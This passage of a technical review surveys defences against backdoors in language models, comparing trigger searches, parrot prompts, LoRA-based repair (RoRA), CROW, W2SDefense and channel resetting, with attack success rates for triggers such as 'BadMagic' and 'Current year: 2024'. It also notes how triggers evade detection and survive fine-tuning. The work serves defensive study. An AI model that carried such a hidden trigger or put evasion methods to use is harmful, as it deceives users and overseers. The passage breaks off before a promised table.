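This search works only on classifiers with a fixed set of one-token answers. It took 1,400 minutes on an A100 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while TrojAI allowed one hour for models with up to 8 billion. An attacker can also evade the search with a trigger made of strongly positive words. The search detected none of the ten models backdoored with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", although other positive words also partly activated the backdoor, which makes it easier to notice.

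*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for models that write free text. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts memorised text and looks for pieces that produce the unusual attention and output patterns of a trigger. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with a backdoor for writing vulnerable code. It works best on triggers that are fixed phrases. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

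Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known planted behaviour and searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Imitating a trigger instead of finding it

The defender may not need to know the trigger's words. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from the planted response, which is often easier to notice than the trigger. They freeze the backdoored model and train a "parrot prompt", a set of artificial input vectors that makes the model produce that response. They then freeze the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the normal answer when the prompt is present.

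In the main experiment, the phrase "Current year 2023" made Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B begin their answers with an insult. The method cut the attack success rate (ASR) from about 100% to at most 0.34%, even when the defender knew only the first token of the insult. For Llama trained on OpenOrca, MMLU fell from 47.8% to 45.0% when the defender knew the full insult and to 43.3% when the defender knew only the first token. Training on the real trigger instead of the detected ones left MMLU at 47.6%.

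By TrojAI's formula, those repairs would have Fidelity scores of about 0.94, 0.91 and 1.00. TeleLoRA's estimated score on poisoned models was 0.24, but the TrojAI teams did not know the planted response, and some of those responses varied by prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model's own weights. Their second stage could in principle use a LoRA adapter, though a low-rank update might not overwrite the backdoor as completely.

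*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) trains only an adapter on a reconstructed trigger, but for image classifiers. The method adds the trigger to clean images, keeps their true labels and mixes in unaltered images to preserve accuracy. It can also skip the repair when the evidence for a backdoor is weak, which would avoid the kind of damage TeleLoRA did to clean models.

### What a downloaded model comes without

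The methods for language models need different things from the defender:

| Method | What the defender needs besides the model | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| DUP | Triggered inputs from live use, labelled clean examples | LoRA adapter |
| BadLLM-TG | The poisoned training set, a 70-billion-parameter helper model | The whole classifier |
| CSO-LLM | Labelled clean examples, about a day of computing for a small model | Nothing (search only) |
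| Simulate and Eliminate | At least the start of the planted response, clean prompts and answers | The whole model |

One consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough to run DUP on the 3-billion-parameter models. But the repair can't begin until somebody uses the trigger, and that first attack may already have done its damage. The detector could flag the triggered input in time if the user runs it on every input the model receives. Anti-BAD entrants could have looked for triggered texts among their test inputs, but TrojAI's containers had none.

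The other obstacle is that DUP needs labels, both to choose layers and to preserve accuracy, and a chat model's prompts don't fall into a few known classes. A defender could use another trusted model's answers as training targets, but would still need a new way to choose the layers and a replacement for the term that only rewards disagreement.

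## Why an adapter fine-tuned on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place

A defender can't write repair examples until somebody has found or used the trigger. The simplest alternative is to attach a LoRA adapter to the suspect model and train the adapter on clean examples of an ordinary task. This requires no knowledge of the backdoor, and many people already do it to adapt a downloaded model to their own work. In tests on film reviews, however, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 71% to 100% after LoRA training on clean data, compared with 9% to 78% after full fine-tuning of the same models on the same data.

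### What clean examples can and can't change

Clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor through catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains on new data tends to lose some of what it learned before, which could include the link between trigger and response. In one encouraging example, training on harmless software tasks removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' agents.

The case against is that the trigger never appears in clean data, so training has no misbehaviour to correct. Take a single layer with weights W. For each example, plain gradient descent changes W by a multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the error signal at its output. If we absorb the step sizes into g, the total change and its effect on a trigger direction u are

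ΔW = Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ and ΔWu = Σ gᵢ(xᵢᵀu)

If the clean inputs have no component along u, every xᵢᵀu is zero and the layer responds to the trigger exactly as before. Real triggers share some features with ordinary text, and training also changes the earlier layers, so fine-tuning does disturb the link, but only as a side effect of learning something else. This was largely true of Lin and colleagues' LoRA baseline, which barely weakened the TrojAI backdoors.

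Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning with several methods that train fewer parameters. They planted backdoors in classifiers using IMDB, a set of long film reviews, then fine-tuned the classifiers on clean reviews from SST-2 and measured ASR on that dataset. LoRA always left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning, which they attributed to the small number of weights that LoRA trains. Their results for two versions of P-tuning, which trains artificial prompt vectors, fit that explanation. On RoBERTa, the version with more trainable parameters left an average ASR of 59%, compared with 90% for the other.

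They also used this failure to build a detector. They train a small add-on to the backdoored model on clean texts with random labels, which lowers the model's confidence on ordinary reviews. The detector relies on the backdoor surviving this training, which keeps confidence high on triggered reviews, and it rejects any input with a confidence above 0.7. On RoBERTa with a rare-word trigger, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero.

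### Singular values in two dimensions

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) dispute that low rank is the main problem. They argue that LoRA's corrections are too weak compared with the original weights, as measured by singular values, and that they point in unhelpful directions.

Suppose a film-review classifier has two inputs, one for how favourable the words are and one for the trigger, and two outputs, the scores for "positive" and "negative". Its weights are

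W = [3 0; 0 4]

A favourable review is represented by the input (1, 0), which scores 3 for positive and 0 for negative. Adding the trigger changes the input to (0.6, 0.8), also a vector of length 1, and the scores become 1.8 and 3.2. The classifier now outputs "negative", as the attacker wanted.

If we feed W every vector of length 1, the outputs trace an ellipse that extends 3 from its center along one axis and 4 along the other. These two numbers are the singular values of W. Every matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse (usually tilted, and possibly flattened to a line), and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input.

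Now suppose that clean training produces the adapter

ΔW = [0.1 0; 0 0]

This update adds a little to the positive score of favourable reviews. Its singular values are 0.1 and 0, and its rank is 1 because only one of them is non-zero. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight non-zero singular values, but they can be any size, so low rank and low strength are separate limitations.

### The scaling threshold

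Luong and Chen distinguish two ways for an adapter to defeat a backdoor. It can cancel the trigger's effect directly, like the ideal adapter for "winter ledger", but finding the right direction without knowing the trigger requires extra help, such as a constraint on activations or a clean teacher. Or it can strengthen the correct answer until it outweighs the trigger's effect, which they call task dominance and which is the case their theorem covers.

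In the example, the triggered review's positive score is 1.4 below its negative score. The adapter adds only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the positive score, far too little to close the gap. Multiplying the adapter by s raises this to 0.06s, so the model gives the correct answer once s exceeds 1.4/0.06 ≈ 23.3.

For the general statement, let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with the trigger, both of length 1. Let c be the vector with 1 at the correct label, −1 at the attacker's label and 0 elsewhere, so that c·Wx is the correct label's lead. Write σ_W and σ_Δ for the largest singular values of W and ΔW. The theorem assumes that

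1. the backdoor works: c·Wx′ ≤ −ρ_bd‖c‖σ_W
2. the adapter favours the correct label on the clean input: c·ΔWx ≥ ρ_cl‖c‖σ_Δ
3. the trigger changes the adapter's contribution only a little: |c·ΔW(x′ − x)| ≤ ρ_tr‖c‖σ_Δ

The three ρ's are numbers between 0 and 1. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the theorem says that the correct label beats the attacker's on x′ for every scale

s > s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_W / σ_Δ

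In the example, ρ_bd = 0.247, ρ_cl = 0.707, ρ_tr = 0.283 and σ_W/σ_Δ = 40, which gives 23.3 again.

The first assumption is that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd, but the proof mistakenly uses the opposite inequality, that it is at most that strong. The example also meets the assumption with ρ_bd = 0.1, for which the formula gives s* = 9.4. But at s = 10 the positive score is still 0.8 too low, so the backdoor still works. Setting ρ_bd = 1 makes the theorem true for every backdoor, because a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1 by at most its largest singular value. This raises the guaranteed threshold in the example to about 94.

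Even when corrected, the theorem covers only one linear layer and one input at a time. With three or more labels, the correct label can outscore the attacker's and still lose to another. The threshold is also sufficient but not necessary, so an adapter below it may still remove a backdoor. In the example, an adapter that subtracts 1.8 times the trigger input from the negative score would stop the backdoor, even though it has no effect on clean reviews and so fails the second assumption.

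### Are LoRA's updates too weak?

Luong and Chen found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the original weights in every layer they measured. This fits their account, but they didn't measure the updates from full fine-tuning, which causes more forgetting. Full fine-tuning may also change the weights very little, as it did in the small models that Khilar examined. If its updates are as weak as LoRA's, weakness can't explain why it causes more forgetting.

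One proposed explanation is that LoRA learns little about the clean task because the poisoned model can already do most of it. This fits BERT and RoBERTa better than LLaMA. Before any fine-tuning, the BERT and RoBERTa models with the rare-word trigger got 76% and 81% of SST-2 reviews right. LLaMA got only 51%, no better than guessing, so its adapter had nearly everything to learn, yet the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning.

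The evidence on direction is weaker. The leading direction of each update had a low but non-zero cosine similarity to the 32 leading directions of the original weights. Luong and Chen say these 32 may include the trigger's direction. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of BERT-large, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03, and the largest of 32 such values is around 0.07. Some overlap is therefore expected by chance, and an update could overlap with the leading directions without overlapping with the trigger's.

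### How RoRA changes LoRA training

Luong and Chen's remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), makes three changes, each aimed at one quantity in the threshold.

The first raises ρ_cl. During training, RoRA randomly drops a tenth of the original weights' contribution, which forces the adapter to learn more of the task. RoRA restores the original weights in full after training.

The second is a penalty meant to lower ρ_tr. If U and V hold the output and input directions that go with W's singular values, RoRA adds

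λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

to the training loss, with λ = 10. This discourages the adapter from using the original model's directions, where the trigger's may lie. It makes sense only if U and V contain just the leading directions, and the formula gives no cut-off. With all the directions of a square, invertible W, the penalty would equal λ(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²), which shrinks the adapter whichever way it points.

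The third change comes after training, when RoRA multiplies the adapter in the top three layers by s = σ_W/σ_Δ, so that the adapter's largest singular value matches that of the original weights. In the example, s = 40, well above the 23.3 needed. In general, this scaling is enough only if ρ_cl − ρ_tr exceeds the backdoor's actual strength. Luong and Chen assume that the first two changes bring that difference close to 1.

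The finished update contains strong directions unlike those in the original weights, and these may harm the model's other abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) calls them "intruder dimensions" and found that they cause forgetting. Shrinking them barely changed performance on the new task but made the model much better at predicting its pretraining text. Ordinary LoRA training often produced them too, so its updates are not weak everywhere, but RoRA is designed to encourage them. The forgetting may not matter in a film-review classifier, which does only one task, but a chat model could lose abilities that the fine-tuning data don't cover. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the task they trained for, so their results can't be converted into TrojAI's Fidelity score.

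### Results by model and trigger

The models were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, each with an ASR above 95% before repair. One trigger was the rare word "mn" and the other was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The clean data were SST-2 film reviews or CR product reviews, and the attacker had used other review datasets. Each cell gives ASR followed by accuracy on clean reviews, in per cent:

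| Data, model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT, word | 77.6 / 93.1 | 99.7 / 92.0 | 7.5 / 92.5 |
| SST-2, BERT, sentence | 68.2 / 92.5 | 100.0 / 92.5 | 10.5 / 91.7 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa, word | 13.8 / 95.4 | 99.7 / 95.7 | 6.5 / 96.0 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 / 95.6 | 87.1 / 95.7 | 17.1 / 95.8 |
| SST-2, LLaMA, word | 33.7 / 92.2 | 100.0 / 95.9 | 2.3 / 93.7 |
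| SST-2, LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 / 94.0 | 100.0 / 96.1 | 11.9 / 94.3 |
| CR, BERT, word | 43.2 / 90.5 | 92.6 / 89.5 | 2.7 / 88.7 |
| CR, BERT, sentence | 27.7 / 91.4 | 84.2 / 88.9 | 1.5 / 89.3 |
| CR, RoBERTa, word | 46.1 / 92.6 | 99.9 / 92.0 | 7.3 / 93.8 |
| CR, RoBERTa, sentence | 20.3 / 92.9 | 98.8 / 92.7 | 4.8 / 92.9 |
| CR, LLaMA, word | 99.6 / 91.9 | 100.0 / 92.4 | 4.4 / 92.8 |
| CR, LLaMA, sentence | 90.2 / 93.0 | 100.0 / 92.4 | 10.2 / 92.1 |

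Averaged over the twelve rows, ASR is 45% for full fine-tuning, 97% for LoRA and 7% for RoRA. Accuracy averages about 93% for all three. Some of RoRA's ASRs are as low as those of the clean classifier in Arora and colleagues' tests. RoRA adds 6 to 15 milliseconds to a training step of about 90 milliseconds.

The comparison somewhat favours RoRA. Luong and Chen copied the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from Zhao and colleagues, but report the best of several runs for their own method. They also searched for good settings, and the results depend heavily on the dropout rate. On LLaMA with the word trigger, ASR was 2.3% in the main result, where RoRA dropped a tenth of the weights, but 54% when it dropped a twentieth. A defender who didn't know the trigger would see good accuracy either way and couldn't tell which model still had a working backdoor.

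Luong and Chen also tested on CoLA, where the task is to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Full fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 98% in every case, while RoRA ranged from 5% to 75%. These figures are hard to interpret because the attacker's label was 0, which in standard CoLA means "ungrammatical", and putting "mn" into a sentence usually does make it ungrammatical. Even a clean model would have a high ASR just by answering correctly.

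### Which part of RoRA does the work

Luong and Chen also trained with the dropout or the penalty alone. These are the ASRs on SST-2, in per cent:

| Model and trigger | LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, word | 99.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1 | 65.7 | 93.8 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA, word | 100.0 | 23.0 | 77.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100.0 | 12.8 | 98.4 | 11.9 |

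Dropout accounts for most of the backdoor removal in three of the four cases, without any rescaling. It may make the adapter both stronger and better at the task, but the published figures don't separate the two effects. The penalty alone did almost nothing against the sentence trigger.

Rescaling an ordinary LoRA adapter gives the most direct support for the theory. On LLaMA with the word trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near its maximum as the scaling factor s grew, then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. At s = 128, accuracy on clean reviews fell too. RoRA needed a much smaller s.

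Some evidence also suggests that rank isn't the main obstacle. On BERT with the word trigger, three LoRA variants (PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA) left an ASR of 35% to 56% on SST-2, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning. With the sentence trigger, though, ASR stayed at about 100% for all three. RoRA worked well at ranks from 4 to 32 and slightly worse at 64. Training plain LoRA at increasing ranks would test this more directly.

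Luong and Chen describe RoRA as a general improvement for LoRA methods, and it helped all three variants on RoBERTa. But on LLaMA with the sentence trigger, the attack success rate was still 69% to 94% after RoRA in four of six tests.

### Clean fine-tuning on FLAN-T5

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about clean fine-tuning. In a poster on the same work, *On Trojans in Language Models*, they call it "surprisingly effective". They worked with FLAN-T5, a family of models trained to follow instructions, and planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." at the end of positive SST-2 reviews. The phrase then made the model call negative reviews positive. To repair it, they fine-tuned on clean restaurant reviews from Yelp or product reviews from Amazon. These are the ASRs for the smallest model,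 with 80 million parameters, in per cent:

| Tested on | Before repair | 20,000 Yelp reviews | 20,000 Amazon reviews | 100,000 Yelp reviews | Model never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 9.9 |
| IMDB | 72.9 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Yelp | 85.0 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Amazon | 77.5 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 3.7 |

Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed. A model with 780 million parameters behaved similarly. After repair, its attack success rate (ASR) was 59% to 65% on SST-2 and 6% to 11% on the other datasets.

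The repair mostly stopped the backdoor from spreading to other kinds of review, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time on SST-2, where the attacker had planted it. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in SST-2, and that the Yelp and Amazon reviews didn't help it unlearn this combination. SST-2's reviews are also very short, so the trigger phrase makes up more of the text.

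Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, had used the same model family and concluded that further training "cannot cure" a backdoor. Their trigger was a whole rewritten instruction, and their clean data came from different tasks, such as detecting hate speech or sorting questions by type. ASR stayed between 74% and 100%. The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions, because in both the backdoor largely survived on the data where the attacker had planted it.

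### Why the studies disagree

The best-supported explanation for the difference between the FLAN-T5 and LoRA results is that Raghuram and colleagues updated all the weights in FLAN-T5. They say their results don't depend on this choice, but they report no LoRA repair to support that claim. Zhao and colleagues found a large difference between full training and LoRA with the same model, trigger and data.

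The choice of test data also matters. Zhao and colleagues measured ASR on the dataset they had used for the repair, so the comparable FLAN-T5 results are those on Yelp and Amazon. These range from 5% to 22%, close to the 9% to 14% that full fine-tuning left on RoBERTa. When they used SST-2 for both the poisoning and the repair, full fine-tuning left a higher ASR in eight of nine cases. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, the ASR rose from 14% to 99.7%.

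Fine-tuning on clean data from the dataset used to plant a backdoor doesn't always remove it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that clean SST-2 training nearly erased an ordinary SST-2 backdoor in two small models but not in a third, and that a trigger optimised to survive such training kept working in all three.

How well full fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the model and the trigger. With the same data and triggers, the attack success rate on SST-2 remained at 68% to 78% for BERT but fell to between 9% and 14% for RoBERTa. A trigger based on sentence structure still worked 58% of the time on RoBERTa. FLAN-T5's trigger is a fixed phrase, which is closer to the added-sentence trigger, and full fine-tuning removed that one more easily than the sentence-structure trigger.

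RoRA's low ASR scores come from the same kind of test as FLAN-T5's good results. The attacker poisoned the models on IMDB or another review dataset, and Luong and Chen then trained them on SST-2 or CR and measured ASR on that same dataset. Testing the repaired SST-2 models on IMDB reviews that contain the trigger would show whether RoRA had removed the backdoor or only stopped it from working on the new dataset.

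## Trigger-free training with a constraint on activations or a clean teacher

Training on clean examples teaches an adapter how to handle ordinary text, but not where an unknown trigger acts. Three methods add other guidance, and each follows the same steps on any suspect model. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) penalises abrupt changes in a model's activations from layer to layer. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces W2SDefense, which trains the suspect model to imitate a small clean one. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents a method that looks for the parts of a model that backdoors tend to change, then resets them.

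| Method | Does it train a LoRA adapter? | Clean data needed | Assumption about backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROW | Yes | 100 instructions with answers | Triggers make activations change abruptly between layers |
| W2SDefense | Yes, at rank 512 | A labelled training set for the task, and a small clean model | A backdoor fades when the model's features match a clean model's |
| Li and Kim's repair | Only if the suspect model came as an adapter, which it then edits | 500 instructions for each of six test backdoors, and 200 for a final fine-tune | Different backdoors change the same parts of the feed-forward blocks |

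### How CROW smooths the layers

A language model keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each token and updates it at every layer. Min and colleagues compared the hidden states of neighbouring layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Triggered prompts disrupted this similarity in the early and middle layers of a backdoored Llama-2-7B but had little effect on it in a clean model.

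CROW turns this observation into a loss. If h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, the consistency loss is

L_cons = average over l and t of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l−1, t))]

A layer that turns (1, 0) into (0.98, 0.2) adds a term of 0.02 to this average, while one that turns it into (0.6, 0.8) adds a term of 0.4.

The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW creates a disturbance of its own. Each training step has four parts:

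1. Run a clean example through the model and compute L_cons.
2. Calculate how L_cons depends on the input embeddings E, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Shift every number in E by ε = 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss: E′ = E + ε · sign(∂L_cons/∂E).
3. Run the model on E′ and compute the consistency loss again, as L′_cons.
4. Adjust the adapter to lower L = L_LM + α · L′_cons, where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text.

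Min and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a trigger makes a small change to the embeddings, which the layers then amplify. If each of 32 layers enlarges the change by 10%, it ends up 21 times as big. They argue that keeping the hidden states of neighbouring layers close forces each layer to pass the change on at its original size.

This doesn't strictly follow. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never moves a number by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11, so it can amplify small changes. The perturbation in step 2 helps because it tests the layers near each clean input as well as at the input itself. When Min and colleagues left it out, ASR after repair rose from 2% to 19% for one refusal backdoor and from 20% to 49% for another.

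### CROW's results by attack and model

Min and colleagues planted backdoors that made models either insult the user or refuse harmless requests. BadNets used the word "BadMagic" as its trigger, VPI used "Discussing OpenAI" and Sleeper used "Current year: 2024". MTBA put one of the three into each poisoned prompt, and CTBA put in all three at once. Each cell gives ASR before and after CROW, in per cent:

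| Behaviour and attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, BadNets | 65.0 → 0.5 | 74.5 → 2.7 | 92.3 → 1.0 |
| Insult, VPI | 13.8 → 0.0 | 81.7 → 0.8 | 72.7 → 0.9 |
| Insult, Sleeper | 5.1 → 0.0 | 13.2 → 0.0 | 9.3 → 0.0 |
| Insult, MTBA | 18.6 → 0.0 | 28.1 → 4.6 | 12.1 → 0.0 |
| Insult, CTBA | 63.3 → 2.1 | 88.7 → 2.3 | 80.2 → 7.2 |
| Refusal, BadNets | 94.5 → 19.6 | 91.5 → 2.5 | 92.1 → 2.5 |
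| Refusal, VPI | 99.0 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.0 | 92.4 → 0.6 |
| Refusal, Sleeper | 54.9 → 0.6 | 92.7 → 0.0 | 58.3 → 0.6 |
| Refusal, MTBA | 89.9 → 0.5 | 93.3 → 7.5 | 95.9 → 4.3 |
| Refusal, CTBA | 82.2 → 2.4 | 82.2 → 25.0 | 87.8 → 0.6 |

CROW lowered average ASR from 67% to 3%, while plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples left it at 48%. Four of the 30 CROW results are above 5%, although Min and colleagues describe them as consistently below it. Several of the insult backdoors barely worked before the repair, so removing them is weak evidence that CROW is effective. For a backdoor that inserted a line of code into Python programs, CROW cut ASR from 63% to 0.9% on CodeLlama-7B and from 73% to 3% on the 13-billion-parameter version. Each repair took less than four minutes on an A100.

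The repair can reduce general ability. Min and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades out of 10. On the refusal backdoors, Mistral's average score fell from 5.2 to 4.5. On the insult backdoors, Llama-2-7B's rose from 2.5 to 3.8, but plain fine-tuning raised it to 5.3, so the consistency constraint seems to have limited the improvement.

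CROW also depends on α, which a defender would struggle to choose. Min and colleagues set it to 5.5 for insults and code but to 11 for refusals, which assumes some idea of what the backdoor does. For the refusal backdoor whose ASR remained at 19.6%, they report that raising α by 1 brought ASR below 3%. As with RoRA's dropout rate, a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell that α needed raising. Always setting α high can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. On CodeLlama-7B, doubling α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

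### How a small teacher guides a large student

W2SDefense starts with BERT, a model of 110 million parameters that the defender downloads from its official source and assumes to be clean. The defender fine-tunes all of BERT's weights on clean, labelled examples of the task. BERT then acts as the teacher while a LoRA adapter trains on the suspect model, the student, with the loss

L = α · cross-entropy(student, true label) + β · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + γ · mean of (h_student − h_teacher)²

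The first term is the ordinary training loss on the labels. The second penalizes divergence between the student's label probabilities and the teacher's, both softened with a temperature of T = 2. DUP uses a similar divergence to push a student away from a poisoned teacher. The third term, feature alignment, pulls the student's last hidden state towards the teacher's. The two models' hidden states have different widths, so an extra linear layer on the teacher converts its features to the student's width.

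This training never uses the trigger, so it isn't obvious why it should remove a backdoor. Zhao, Wu and colleagues argue that alignment makes the student's features carry more information about the correct label. That may be true for clean text, but it doesn't determine how the student responds to a trigger.

A likelier explanation is that alignment gives the adapter much more to learn. Once the student labels a review correctly, cross-entropy produces almost no error signal, so the weights stop changing. The alignment term keeps producing an error signal until thousands of feature values match the teacher's. The student's final features then have new meanings, so the direction in which the trigger used to push them may no longer correspond to the attacker's label.

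Ablations support this. When the trigger was an added sentence, training with labels alone left an ASR of 83% to 100% on film reviews. Labels plus the teacher's probabilities left 69% to 91%, while labels plus feature alignment left 5% to 6% on two models and 33% on the third. With all three terms, ASR was 9% to 11%.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also found that raising the rank did not help plain LoRA remove the backdoor, which supports Luong and Chen's view that low rank isn't the main obstacle. W2SDefense itself uses a rank of 512, which is so high that the adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has a quarter as many weights as the matrix.

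### W2SDefense's results

The students were LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These are averages over the three, in per cent, for film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (CR) and news articles with four topics (AG's News):

| Data and trigger | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, W2SDefense | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Accuracy, W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 97.5 | 5.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| SST-2, added sentence | 91.1 | 10.2 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
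| SST-2, sentence structure | 19.8 | 15.7 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| CR, rare word | 95.4 | 5.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CR, added sentence | 94.0 | 11.2 | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| CR, sentence structure | 20.3 | 13.5 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| AG's News, rare word | 93.4 | 7.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| AG's News, added sentence | 93.9 | 16.6 | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| AG's News, sentence structure | 89.2 | 33.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |

W2SDefense reduced accuracy very little and made almost no difference to clean models. The sentence-structure trigger had little effect on reviews even after plain LoRA training, so news was the only hard test for this trigger, and there Vicuna still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47%. In another test, where the prompt's wording was the trigger, Qwen still had an ASR of 34%.

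Zhao, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same poisoned models in full on clean film reviews. With the rare-word trigger, this left an ASR of 7% on LLaMA3, 17% on Vicuna and 81% on Qwen, compared with 2%, 6% and 7% for W2SDefense. The teacher therefore lowers the ASR further than training more weights does. The triggers match those in RoRA's tests, but the models don't, so these figures are not enough to tell which method works better.

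A drawback of using this method for classification is that the defender must already have a clean model that does the task. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, BERT alone labelled about 93% of film reviews correctly. If the teacher is as accurate, repairing the suspect model gains the defender only about three percentage points over using the teacher itself.

Repairing a model is more valuable when it generates text, which BERT can't do. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested this with a trigger that made Qwen summarise Chinese radiology reports as "no special concern needed". The repair reduced the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2%. The teacher was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student, and a defender would need a reason to trust it.

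### Which components carry a backdoor

Li and Kim planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and separated the resulting weight changes into those in the attention matrices and those in the feed-forward blocks, which they call MLPs. They then undid some of the changes and checked whether the trigger still worked:

- When they undid every change to attention, the backdoor survived.
- When they undid every change to the feed-forward blocks, it disappeared.
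- When they undid the feed-forward changes in a run of consecutive layers, the backdoor survived unless the run covered at least twelve of them. If they undid the attention changes as well, four to six layers were enough.
- When they moved the feed-forward changes to different layers, the backdoor still worked.

They conclude that the feed-forward blocks store the link between trigger and response in many redundant copies, while attention strengthens the trigger's signal and passes it on. Lelle's analysis of the RFC trigger, which used a different model and technique, also pointed to the feed-forward blocks. A repair that changes only a few layers is therefore likely to miss some copies.

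The finding has limits. Li and Kim also write that a backdoor survives as long as a few changed feed-forward blocks remain, which is hard to reconcile with the twelve-layer threshold. The test shows only where training stored the backdoor when it could change both attention and feed-forward components, and an attacker who trains an adapter on the attention matrices alone leaves no feed-forward changes to undo. Attention also mattered more on Mistral-7B, where Li and Kim's repair left an ASR of 53% when it covered the feed-forward blocks and two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer), and 8% when it covered the feed-forward blocks and eight heads.

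### Resetting the parts that test backdoors change

A defender can't undo an attacker's changes without the original weights. Li and Kim instead plant their own test backdoors in the suspect model to find out which parts of it this training changes. For each of six made-up trigger-response pairs, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!", they train two copies of the suspect model, one on clean examples plus the test backdoor and the other on the clean examples only. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives Δ, the change due to the test backdoor.

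They then score each channel j, which is one unit of a feed-forward block together with its weights:

sⱼ = mean size of Δⱼ + λ · mean over pairs of test backdoors of max(0, cosine similarity of their Δⱼ)

The first term is large if test backdoors change the channel a lot, and the second is large if they change it in the same direction. When the defender has the full model, the repair resets the highest-scoring channels to random values, 3% of them in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B. When the suspect model came as a LoRA adapter, the repair sets 35% to 40% of the adapter's feed-forward channels to zero. A short fine-tune on 200 clean examples then restores fluency.

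Li and Kim compare the second term, direction, to antigens shared by variants of a virus, but it made little difference in their own results. On a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the ASR after scoring by size alone was 10.3%, compared with 10.7% using both terms and 77% using direction alone. Adding direction to size did preserve slightly more general ability, with an average of 59.4% on ten tests instead of 58.9%.

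The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it works much better if the test backdoors produce the same kind of response as the hidden one. Channels chosen with insult backdoors worked well against other insult backdoors, whatever the trigger. Resetting them left a refusal backdoor with an ASR of 84%, compared with 7.5% for channels chosen with refusal backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the planted behaviour could run the search for several kinds of behaviour and reset all the channels it finds, but this would reduce the model's abilities more. Li and Kim don't report testing this.

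### The dispute over learning rates

Li and Kim criticize some earlier results for depending on "unrealistic choices such as very large learning rates", and their main example is CROW. Min and colleagues trained CROW's adapters at a learning rate of 0.001, while Li and Kim put the usual range for LoRA at 0.0001 to 0.0002. W2SDefense used 0.0002, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

Li and Kim ran CROW again at a learning rate of 0.00001, training all the weights instead of an adapter. They used the same five attacks and the same two behaviours. These are average ASRs after repair, in per cent:

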